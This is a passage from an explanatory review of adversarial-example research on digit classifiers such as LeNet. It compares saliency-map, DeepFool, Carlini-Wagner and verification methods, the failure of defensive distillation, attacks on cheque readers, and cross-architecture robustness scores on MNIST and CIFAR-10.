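In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues reran the original attack on their own LeNet-5 and tested two refinements. The original attack treats the nine other digits alike, so it can waste pixels on lowering the score of a digit that already has almost no probability. The first refinement weights each digit by its current probability. The second also favours pixels that still have room to brighten.

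Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), compared the saliency-map attack with one that works in the other direction. It starts by allowing changes to every pixel, then rules out the least useful ones until it can no longer fool the network. Their MNIST network was larger than a LeNet, with four convolutional layers, and they set no distortion limit. All the attacks in the table are targeted.

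| Attack | Network | Success rate | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, 2015 | LeNet, 99.41% accurate | 97.10% | 32 |
| Saliency map, 2020 rerun | LeNet-5, 99.49% accurate | 87.34% | 44.6 |
| Weighted by probability | same LeNet-5 | 96.98% | 38.1 |
| Weighted, favouring darker pixels | same LeNet-5 | 98.68% | 35.5 |
| Saliency map, no limit | four convolutional layers | 100% | 45 or 56 |
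| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | same four-layer network | 100% | 16 |

The better-trained LeNet in the second row appears harder to fool mostly because the attack used a weak search. Combey and colleagues found a 96.7% success rate on a less accurate copy (98.94% accuracy on test digits), close to the 2015 result. Under their strongest attack, the gap between the two copies shrank from nine percentage points to about one.

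The last two rows support the same conclusion. The saliency-map attack never restores a pixel it has changed, so poor early choices still count toward the total. The 32 pixels are therefore an upper limit on the number needed to fool that LeNet, and the true minimum could be much lower.

The gradient can mislead the attack because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while the attack usually moves a pixel all the way from 0 to 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well gradients predict the effect of such full changes on CIFAR-10 photographs. For nine networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. For an ordinarily trained network, it was slightly negative. The gradient's sign predicted the effect better than its size did. Digit networks may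 behave more regularly, but the same error is possible.

Recent pixel counts for digits come from networks similar to LeNet. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) used a small convolutional network with sigmoid units, whose curve flattens at both ends like the tanh in the 1998 LeNet-5. On 100 training digits, its best method changed about 11 pixels on average, and two others changed about 17 and 29. These averages, all from one network and one set of images, vary as much as the counts for different networks in the table. *σ-zero* (2024) reported medians of 22 and 13 pixels on two MNIST models. With 24 pixels allowed, its attack fooled one model on 61% of digits and the other on 87%. Podder and Ghosh, in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), report 7.5% accuracy under the saliency-map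 attack but give no pixel count, so their result cannot be compared with these.

### Hard and easy digits

In the 2015 experiment, 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Other digits were hard to turn into 1 or 7 but easy to turn into 0, 8 or 9. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that can only add ink. Specks can add the missing parts of an 8 to a 1, but they can't remove the loops of an 8 to leave a 1.

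Papernot and colleagues offered a different explanation after tracking the network's probabilities during the attacks. Hard combinations needed more pixels to stop the network from classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of pixels for every combination. They concluded that the network is more confident about some digits than others. Both explanations could be true, and the erasing attack could help separate them. If the ink explanation is right, the digits that are hard and easy to attack by adding ink should be reversed when the attack erases it. However, the group published results by digit only for the attack that adds ink.

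The average pixel count alone is a poor measure of difficulty because it leaves out failures. If an attack can turn only the thinnest 8s into 1s, the few successes may look cheap. The group therefore ran the attack under nine distortion limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and recorded the success rate τ and the average distortion d at each. The hardness of turning digit s into digit t is the area under the curve of d against τ:

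H(s, t) ≈ Σₖ (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (dₖ + dₖ₊₁) / 2

Suppose the success rate and average distortion are 20% and 1% at a limit of 2%, 60% and 3% at a limit of 5%, and 100% and 6% at a limit of 13%. The hardness is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 2.6. If the success rate had never risen above 60%, the sum would have been only 0.8, and the combination would have looked easier than it was. The measure therefore works only if nearly every attempt succeeds at the highest limit.

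Computing hardness requires thousands of attacks. Papernot's group also proposed a quicker measure, adversarial distance, which is one minus the share of pixel pairs with positive saliency before the attack begins. A value near 1 means that almost no pair looks useful. Averaged over 1,000 images, adversarial distance ranked the combinations much as hardness did. The group suggested rating a whole network by its smallest value over many images and targets. This is riskier because a network can have uninformative gradients at the original image and still be easy to fool with a search that does not rely on them.

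### Are visible specks a small change?

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the altered digits. They recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels were set to full brightness (112 pixels, the attack's limit), and 71% when more were.

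Most people could still read the digits with the specks added, but people's error rate doubled from about 5% to 10%. People also misread some of the images that fooled LeNet, so those images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. When the attack changed each chosen pixel's value by 0.7 or less, people read the digits about as well as the originals, but the attack had to change more pixels.

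The paper also claims that people cannot perceive the alterations, but participants in the study were only asked to name the digit, not to say whether it had been altered. Bright specks on a black background are easy to see. Carlini and Wagner described even their own digits, which had half as many changed pixels, as visibly altered. Papernot's group found that a simple program could also detect the specks, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in altered digits than in ordinary ones. They did not expect this test to work reliably on other kinds of images.

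Turning 32 blank pixels to full brightness makes a change with an L2 length of √32, or about 5.7. That is below the maximum of 7 for the FGSM attack at ε = 0.25, which greys the whole image. By L∞, however, the change is as large as possible. Whether the specks count as small depends on who looks at the image. A clerk checking each digit would notice them, but they hardly matter when a machine sorts mail or reads forms unattended.

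An attack can work without making the image look like the target digit. Such a resemblance would make the network's answer less absurd, and Papernot and colleagues found some when they ran their attack on a blank image. They could clearly recognise the results for four targets, 0, 2, 3 and 5. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this with their stronger attacks, none of the ten results was recognisable, but the network still classified them as the target digits.

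### Black-and-white images and cheques

NCR's machines used a LeNet to read bank cheques, and cheque-processing systems typically convert the image to black and white first. Each pixel then has only two possible values, which rules out the faint changes that FGSM makes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers of black-and-white images with black-box attacks that used only the probabilities a model returned.

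Balkanski and colleagues attacked 100 black-and-white MNIST digits that a small network with two convolutional layers had classified correctly. Flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels fooled the network on 80% of them. This result isn't directly comparable to the 32 pixels for Papernot's LeNet, because here any wrong digit counted as a success. They also trained a network with the LeNet-5 architecture on black-and-white lowercase letters. They limited the number of flipped pixels to one fifth of the number of inked pixels in the letter, and fooled the network on nearly every letter. An attack that tried pixels in random order fooled it on only about 65%, so the choice of pixels made a large difference.

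Isolated flipped pixels are conspicuous in a black-and-white image. When the researchers allowed flips only along the edges of strokes, the attack needed slightly more pixels, but the changes were much harder to notice. This is another reason not to treat L0, the number of changed pixels, as a measure of what people see.

A classifier for black-and-white images need not be this fragile. Balkanski's group proved that a linear classifier can exist in which every class contains at least one image that survives many pixel flips, about 166 for ten classes and 784 pixels. This guarantee covers only the most robust image in each class. For a random image of the same size and a two-class classifier, their other theorem guarantees an average of only 3.5 flips. Neither result concerns a classifier trained to read digits.

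They then attacked text readers in practical use. On handwritten amounts from a Uruguayan bank's cheques, a network that combined a convolutional layer with recurrent layers (which read a sequence step by step) was about as vulnerable as the MNIST network. Tesseract, a widely used open-source reader, was also vulnerable on printed text. For about half of 100 four-letter words, flipping one pixel made it read a different English word.

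Commercial cheque readers were harder to fool. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply major US banks. It reads the amount twice, once in figures and once in words, and flags the cheque if the two disagree. An attack therefore counted as a success only if both readings gave the same wrong amount, which happened with 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%). In one case the software read $401 as $701 in both places. In the successful attacks where the software gave the wrong amount with high confidence, an average of about 12 pixels had been changed in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

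The second reading probably explains much of the drop from nearly 100% on single characters. The software is proprietary, so we cannot tell from this result how NCR's LeNet machines would have performed. The researchers altered image files, not paper cheques, and the attacks that produced a confident misreading took more than 10,000 queries per cheque on average. A bank could make this attack considerably harder by limiting repeated submissions or hiding the software's confidence scores.

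## Measuring the smallest change that fools LeNet

The pixel counts for LeNet in the previous section are only upper limits, and the same problem arises with every norm. For an image x, the quantity of interest is the distance to the closest image that the network classifies differently:

ρ(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which F(x′) ≠ F(x)

The distance ρ depends on the network, the image and the norm, but not on the attack used to estimate it. Trying every image is impossible, since there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels. If a search finds a change of length 2 that fools the network, ρ is at most 2, but it could be 0.5. A weak search therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Showing that ρ is at least some value requires proving that no closer image fools the network.

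### DeepFool

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) started with linear classifiers, for which the smallest change that reaches the boundary can be calculated exactly. If a classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and decides by its sign, the boundary between the classes is flat, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular, with length |s| / ‖w‖. The linear classifier in the earlier worked example had 784 weights of ±0.05, so ‖w‖ is 1.4. A digit with a score of 2 is then 2/1.4 = 1.43 from the boundary, or about 0.05 per pixel if the change is spread evenly.

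The boundaries of a deep network are curved, so DeepFool repeats this calculation:

1. Compute the ten class scores f and their gradients at the current image.
2. For every other digit k, treat its boundary with the original digit (class 0 in the formula) as flat, and estimate the distance to it as dₖ = |fₖ − f₀| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f₀‖.
3. Move the image straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
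4. If the network still gives the original answer, start again from the new image.

Suppose the network classifies an image as a 7, and the scores for 1 and 9 are lower by 4 and 6 points. If the gradient differences have lengths 2 and 5, the estimated distances to the boundaries are 4/2 = 2 for the 1 and 6/5 = 1.2 for the 9. DeepFool therefore moves the image toward the 9, even though the 1 has the second-highest score. Because the last step tends to land exactly on the boundary, the researchers lengthened the total change by 2% to push the image across. The method usually needed fewer than three rounds. It is untargeted and is not guaranteed to find the shortest change.

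The table gives the average L2 length of the change divided by the L2 length of the image. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Images | Test error | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
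| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | not given | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | not given | 0.047 |

On LeNet's digits, DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds. FGSM's perturbations were five times as large as DeepFool's, but this ratio overstates the difference between the attacks. DeepFool found a separate distance for each image, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, and most of those images would have needed a smaller one.

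LeNet withstood larger changes than the other network tested on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Network in Network, a newer and deeper design, made half as many errors as LeNet on unaltered photographs, but slightly smaller changes fooled it. The gap is modest and comes from only one pair of networks, but it is early evidence that a more accurate architecture is not necessarily more robust.

### A linear programme for a ReLU LeNet

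*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) measures distance by L∞ and uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Every class score is a weighted sum of the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the same value stays the largest in each max-pooling block.

Their search first runs LeNet on a digit and records the state of every unit. It then takes the runner-up class as the target and looks for the smallest t for which an altered image can meet three conditions: no pixel differs from the original by more than t, every unit keeps its recorded state, and the target scores at least as high as every other class. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so standard software can find the exact optimum by linear programming. With every inequality included from the start, one digit took more than two minutes. The group cut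 this to about 1.5 seconds by starting with a few inequalities and adding others only when a solution violated them.

The optimum is exact only within the linear region searched. A closer adversarial example may lie just beyond the point where a unit switches, or belong to a class other than the runner-up, so the result is still an upper bound on ρ.

Bastani's group summarised the distances with two statistics. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose distance is at most a threshold ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance among those images, so a smaller number is worse for the network. The group set ε to 20 grey levels out of 255, or 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that threshold, five digits with distances of 8, 12, 16, 30 and 45 grey levels would give a frequency of 60% and a severity of 12. Their LeNet, which used ReLUs instead of sigmoid units, classified 99.08% of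 the test digits correctly.

| Search | Adversarial frequency | Adversarial severity (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.01% (one digit in 10,000) | not measurable |
| L-BFGS | 1.32% | 11.9 |
| Linear programme | 7.15% | 12.4 |

FGSM alone would have made this LeNet look almost immune at that budget, but the linear programme found adversarial examples for about 700 more digits. FGSM cannot measure severity because it always changes pixels by the full 20 levels. The comparison with L-BFGS is slightly unfair because the group counted an L-BFGS image only if the wrong class led by a margin, so that the error would survive rounding to whole grey levels.

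The true frequency may be well above even 7.15%. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran DeepFool with the L∞ norm, the average distance for their LeNet was about 0.10, not far above the 0.078 threshold. More than 7% of digits should therefore fall below the threshold, unless the distances cluster tightly around that average or the two LeNets differed.

A weak search can also mislead a researcher about whether a defence works. Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet twice on adversarial examples from L-BFGS. The frequency fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with L-BFGS, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear programme. The network had learned to resist the examples that L-BFGS tends to find, but others remained just as close to the original images. Retraining on examples from the linear programme lowered the frequency to 5.03%.

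The group also tested a 23-layer Network in Network on CIFAR-10. At the same threshold, its frequency was 61.5% and its severity was 2.8 grey levels. Both results were far worse than LeNet's, though the images were photographs instead of digits.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* neither flattens the boundary nor stays inside one linear patch. Carlini and Wagner turned the search into a single quantity to minimise, the size of the change δ plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class t:

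minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max{ Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t } − Z_t(x′), −κ )

Z stands for the logits. If the target digit has a logit of 5 and the leading digit has 8, f is 3. With κ at 0, f drops to 0 once the target's logit equals the leader's, and after that the attack can improve only by making the change smaller. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident error.

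The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the change to the image stays small but the attack never reaches the target class, while too large a value makes the attack cross the boundary at a poor point and change the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that worked, trying 20 values per image and running up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimised v, which can take any value. They also rounded the results to whole grey levels and checked that these still fooled the network.

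Using logits instead of probabilities made a large difference. When a network is nearly certain that a digit is a 7, the probability of a 3 is close to zero and small changes to the image barely affect it, so its gradient is tiny. Near the boundary between the two digits, the gradient is much larger. In one test it grew from about one millionth to one half, and no single value of c works for both gradients. Logits change almost in proportion to the distance moved, so the same value of c works all the way to the boundary.

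The next table covers the first 1,000 MNIST test digits and the network with four convolutional layers from the previous section. "Easiest" is the closest of the nine wrong digits, which corresponds to an untargeted attack, and "hardest" is the furthest.

| Attack | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | untargeted only | untargeted only |
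| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| BIM | L∞ | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.22 | 0.26, with 42% success | no success |

An L2 length of 1.36 is about 0.05 per pixel when spread evenly. Against the same network, DeepFool's changes were 55% longer, so its figure for LeNet in the first table probably also overstates the true distance, by an unknown amount. Measured by L∞, the new attack improved only slightly on BIM. Most of the gain over FGSM came from taking many small steps. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both remain in use, and a later section covers a 2025 study that ran them on five networks.

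### Digits against photographs

These distances differ between digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by much more than the square-root rule predicts. Under that rule, a digit should withstand about twice the change per pixel that a photograph can. DeepFool's L∞ distance was nearly seven times greater for LeNet on digits than on CIFAR-10. For random targets, the Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.16 on digits and 0.013 on photographs, a factor of 12.

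The rule predicts a factor of about 14 for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but the relative L2 distances for LeNet and GoogLeNet differ by a factor of about 105. Photographs are brighter on average than digits, so relative L2 distance doesn't exactly match change per pixel, but this is unlikely to explain the remaining factor of seven.

Image size therefore explains only part of the gap. The higher contrast of digits probably explains some of the rest, and training may also matter. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network had overfitted, with 98% accuracy on training images and 80% on test images, and the boundary-tilting account links overfitting to short distances. A large distance for a LeNet on MNIST mostly reflects the dataset, so comparing it with a modern network's distance on photographs reveals little about the two architectures.

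### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

The Carlini-Wagner attack became known mainly for defeating a defence that had looked very strong on digits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for copying a large network's knowledge into a smaller one. In their version both networks have the same size, and the softmax includes a "temperature" T:

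pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

A high temperature T evens out the probabilities. With two classes and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1 but 52% and 48% at T = 20. The defender trains a first network at high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1. The defender then trains a second network to reproduce these "soft labels", also at high temperature, and sets T back to 1 when the network is put to use. Papernot's group expected the soft labels to discourage overfitting and to make the network less sensitive to small changes.

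Their tests seemed to confirm this. They ran the saliency-map attack on 100 digits with nine targets each, under the same limit of 112 changed pixels. The success rate fell from 95.89% on the ordinary network to 0.45% on one distilled at T = 100. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than 1.3 percentage points at every temperature. On CIFAR-10 photographs, some gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM.

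The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the attacks were failing. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. At T = 1, those logits go into the softmax undivided. A wrong digit that trails by 5 points has a probability of roughly 0.7%. If it trails by 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attacker has no direction to follow. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which is largest, so the decision boundary stays where it was.

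The saliency-map attack can use logits instead of softmax outputs, but it treats all non-target digits alike, and larger logits made this weakness worse. For example, it rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if that pixel also adds 15 to the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. It then succeeded in 96.4% of attempts against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and needed 45 pixels. The comparison shows no benefit from distillation, but it doesn't establish that distillation made the network easier to attack, because they had tuned the repaired attack for the distilled network.

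Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, published in August 2016 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, succeeded on every distilled digit. The average L2 distance for a random target was 2.2, compared with 1.76 without distillation, and it had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05 for T between 1 and 100). Almost all adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network with the confidence parameter κ set to 40 also fooled the distilled network, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients. Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work against the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

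The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classifies distillation as a form of "gradient masking", which hides the gradient without moving the boundary much. Papernot's group later revised the method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Proofs for small networks

Even the Carlini-Wagner attack gives only an upper limit on ρ. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact answers for some digit classifiers. Like Bastani's group they described a ReLU network with linear inequalities, but they let the units switch. Suppose a unit's input z can range from l to u within the budget, with l negative and u positive. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on, and its output y satisfies

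y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

If a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. With one set of conditions per unit, a solver can search for an image within the budget that the network misclassifies, and it either finds one or proves that none exists. Repeating the search at different budgets gives ρ to any desired precision.

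The problem is hard because the number of combinations doubles with every unit that can switch. Tjeng's group therefore first worked out the range of each unit's input, using a quick, rough method and then a slower, tighter one where necessary. A unit whose input stays positive or stays negative for every change within the budget needs no variable. They also dropped any digit whose score could never become the highest.

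Their main example had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by 100 hidden units, which makes it a LeNet in the loose modern sense. Unlike an ordinary LeNet, it had been trained to minimise a provable limit on its worst-case loss, which also tends to stop units from switching. Only about 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs could switch at ε = 0.1. For more than 95% of the digits, the solver did not have to try any unit both ways. Checking all 10,000 test digits took about ten hours on eight processors. Each row below is a separate network with this architecture, trained for the budget shown.

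| L∞ budget ε | Error on unaltered digits | Error PGD found | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

At ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the digits can be altered so that the first network misreads them, and the proof rules out any successful attack within that budget on the other 95.62%. PGD missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable digits. At ε = 0.4 it missed 976 of 4,898, or about a fifth. The digits it missed were mostly those whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples lie just inside the budget.

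Checking time depends more on how many units can switch than on the total number of units. When the group trained the same small architecture on PGD images, about 546 units could switch and each digit took nearly 40 times as long to check. Some checks timed out, so the group could only place the worst-case error between 4.21% and 7.21%. A residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 units was quicker to check, at 15 seconds per image, because its training had left fewer than 2,000 units able to switch, but it misclassified 73% of unaltered photographs. Training for provability lowers accuracy on digits by about a percentage point at ε = 0.1, but it eliminated most of the accuracy on photographs, which is the main reason the early proofs covered useful digit readers but not useful photograph classifiers.

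Among ordinarily trained networks, Tjeng's group computed exact distances only for tiny fully connected ones with two or three hidden layers of 20 units. On these, the best of the faster, approximate proof methods guaranteed less than half the true L∞ distance. The group published no exact figure for an ordinary LeNet. Their method could handle the averaging layers of the 1998 LeNet-5 but not its tanh units, which are curved everywhere. Verification tools have improved since then, and researchers have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. But in the worst case, the work needed for an exact proof on a ReLU network still grows exponentially with the number of units that can switch on or off.

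## LeNet and ResNet-50 attacked on the same digits

To tell how much of LeNet's robustness on MNIST comes from the network and how much from the digits, researchers have to train several architectures on the same images and attack them all in the same way. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) did this with LeNet, ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network from 2015) and a fully connected network with one hidden layer, using both MNIST digits and the small object photographs of CIFAR-10.

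They trained 20 copies of each architecture on each image set, starting each copy from different random weights. They used the same 20 sets of starting weights for digits and photographs, so lucky starting weights could not favour either. The fully connected network had 7,500 hidden units, which gives it about 23 million parameters, roughly as many as ResNet-50. A LeNet with 6 and 16 filters would have about 62,000 parameters on images of this size.

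Each architecture had to accept both kinds of image, so the group enlarged the digits from 28 to 32 pixels per side and gave them three colour channels. This raised the number of input values per digit from 784 to 3,072, which should make the digits easier to attack if vulnerability grows with input size. In preliminary tests, networks trained on the converted digits were slightly less robust than networks trained on the originals. But the two versions used different architectures, so the group could not tell whether the conversion was the cause.

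The group trained LeNet and the fully connected network for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), and ResNet-50 for 125 because it reached high accuracy sooner. No network was trained on attacked images. The group then ran untargeted FGSM at budgets of 0, 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3.

### The robustness score R

Kunhardt's group reduced each network's nine accuracies to one number. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, the score over the interval from ε₀ to ε₁ is

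R = ∫ f(ε) dε / ( f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀) )

This is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the width of the interval and by the accuracy at its start. The group estimated the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines.

Suppose a network's accuracy is 0.99, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10 at ε of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The three trapezoids have areas of 0.0895, 0.060 and 0.025, which sum to 0.1745. Dividing by 0.99 × 0.3 gives R = 0.59. A network that kept its full accuracy up to an ε of about 0.18 (0.59 × 0.3) and misclassified every digit beyond that would have the same score.

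Dividing by clean accuracy adjusts for the difference in difficulty between the image sets. ResNet-50 classified about 99% of the digits correctly but only about 80% of the photographs, so without the division the digits would start with an advantage. But a network that gives every image the same label is right 10% of the time at every budget, so its R is 1, the best possible score. R is therefore meaningful only for networks that classify unaltered images well.

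The score also hides the shape of the curve. One network might hold 99% accuracy up to ε = 0.15 and then collapse, while another's accuracy falls steadily from 99% to zero at ε = 0.3. Both would score about 0.5, but at ε = 0.1 the first still classifies 99% of the digits correctly and the second only 66%.

### Scores after full training

| Architecture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 |
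| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.034 |

Replacing LeNet with ResNet-50 raises the MNIST score by 0.05. Replacing the digits with photographs has about eight times as large an effect, lowering LeNet's score by 0.42 and ResNet-50's by 0.43. In the last row, architecture does matter, since the fully connected network scores far below both convolutional ones despite having as many parameters as ResNet-50. DeepFool reported a similar result on digits, where fooling a LeNet took nearly twice as large a change as fooling a fully connected network.

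The CIFAR-10 column is a poor basis for comparing the architectures. If ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 80% to the 10% of random guessing at the smallest budget, 0.0125, and stayed there, R would be 0.14, which is about what the group measured. Kunhardt and his co-authors note that very large changes saturate an image and push accuracy towards chance, and that some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets. So the gap between 0.097 and 0.139 may largely reflect how often an oversized FGSM step happens to produce the correct label. An interval from 0 to 0.03 would have been more informative for photographs.

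Input size cannot explain the difference between the columns, because the digits and photographs had the same number of input values. Kunhardt's group suggest that digits are more robust partly because they vary in fewer directions than photographs do. This is hard to reconcile with the boundary-tilting account, in which attackers exploit directions that the data leave unused. The digits' high contrast and ease of recognition may also contribute. *Image recognition time for humans predicts adversarial vulnerability for models* measured robustness with a similar area under the accuracy curve and found that images people recognise quickly resist attacks better than images that take them several seconds.

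### How the ranking changed during training

The group also attacked the networks at earlier stages of training. These are the MNIST scores:

| Epoch | LeNet | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.243 | 0.272 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.375 | 0.281 |
| 25 | 0.540 | 0.413 | 0.285 |
| 50 | 0.544 | 0.405 | 0.294 |
| 100 | not measured | 0.487 | not measured |
| 125 | not measured | 0.572 | not measured |
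| 150 | 0.550 | not measured | 0.312 |
| 300 | 0.521 | not measured | 0.313 |

ResNet-50's score more than doubled over training, from 0.243 to 0.572, and 0.085 of that gain came in the last 25 epochs. LeNet scored higher at all four epochs where the group tested both, and LeNet's score at epoch 150 also beat ResNet-50's at epoch 100. ResNet-50 finished with the higher score only because of its last measurement, so the paper's remark that ResNet-50 appears more robust "independent of learning dynamics" is hard to accept.

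The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may explain part of this. The group divided it by ten halfway through training, and ResNet-50's score rose from 0.405 to 0.487 between the measurements before and after that change. They chose the training settings for good performance, with a starting rate ten times higher for ResNet-50 than for LeNet. Another reasonable schedule might have left ResNet-50 with a lower score.

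Kunhardt and colleagues tested for statistically significant differences between image sets and between tasks, but not between architectures. The final scores had standard deviations of 0.011 for the 20 LeNets and 0.040 for the 20 ResNets. A rough check on the published figures with Welch's t-test, which the group used elsewhere, gives a t of about 5.6, so random starting weights are very unlikely to explain the gap. The test cannot rule out the training schedule as an explanation, because it was the same for all 20 copies of each network. The scores of individual networks also overlap, and a ResNet-50 that falls 1.3 standard deviations below the ResNet average does no better than the average LeNet.

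Another experiment trained networks on one image set and then retrained them on the other. LeNets trained first on CIFAR-10 photographs scored 0.503 on digits, slightly below the 0.521 of those trained only on digits. The corresponding ResNet-50 scores were 0.569 and 0.572, which the group counted as no difference. In the other direction, training first on digits raised LeNet's CIFAR-10 score from 0.097 to 0.109 and lowered ResNet-50's from 0.139 to 0.115, though scores this close to chance are hard to interpret. In every case, the images used last affected the score far more than those used first.

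### Digits and objects in the same image

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ both in their images and in what the network must recognise. To separate the two, Kunhardt's group blended each digit M with a photograph C:

F = 0.5 · M + 0.5 · C

The result looks like a faint digit over a faint photograph. One set of networks learned to name the digit and another to name the object. The group made new pairs throughout training, so a network was unlikely to see the same blend twice and could not learn that a 7 tends to go with a truck. Both sets of networks faced the same test images. Kunhardt and colleagues report these scores after full training:

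| Architecture | Digits, MNIST | Digits, blended | Objects, blended | Objects, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.239 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.296 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

The middle columns show the effect of the task. On the same blended images, networks that named the digit scored 2.7 to 6.5 times as high as those that named the object. The first two columns show the effect of the images, with the score falling by about half on the same task. The group concluded that task and images both affect robustness, and that adding a conflicting picture makes a network easier to fool.

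I think halved contrast explains the second finding better than the added photographs do. An attacker needs ε = 0.5 to erase the difference between ink and background on an MNIST digit, but only 0.25 on a blended one. If contrast were all that mattered, each network would fail at half the budget it withstands on MNIST, and R would roughly halve. Halving the three MNIST scores gives 0.26, 0.29 and 0.16, and the measured scores for the blend are 0.24, 0.30 and 0.15. Blending the digits with plain grey instead of photographs would test this directly.

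Contrast also makes the effect of the task harder to isolate. Blending halves the contrast of both the digit and the object, but the digit starts with more, so the part to be classified is bolder in the digit task than in the object task. The fully connected network's score of 0.023 on objects is close to the lowest the method can produce. The trapezoid rule gives 0.021 even if accuracy drops to zero at the first nonzero budget, ε = 0.0125 (about three grey levels out of 255), so the network was already failing on nearly every image at that budget.

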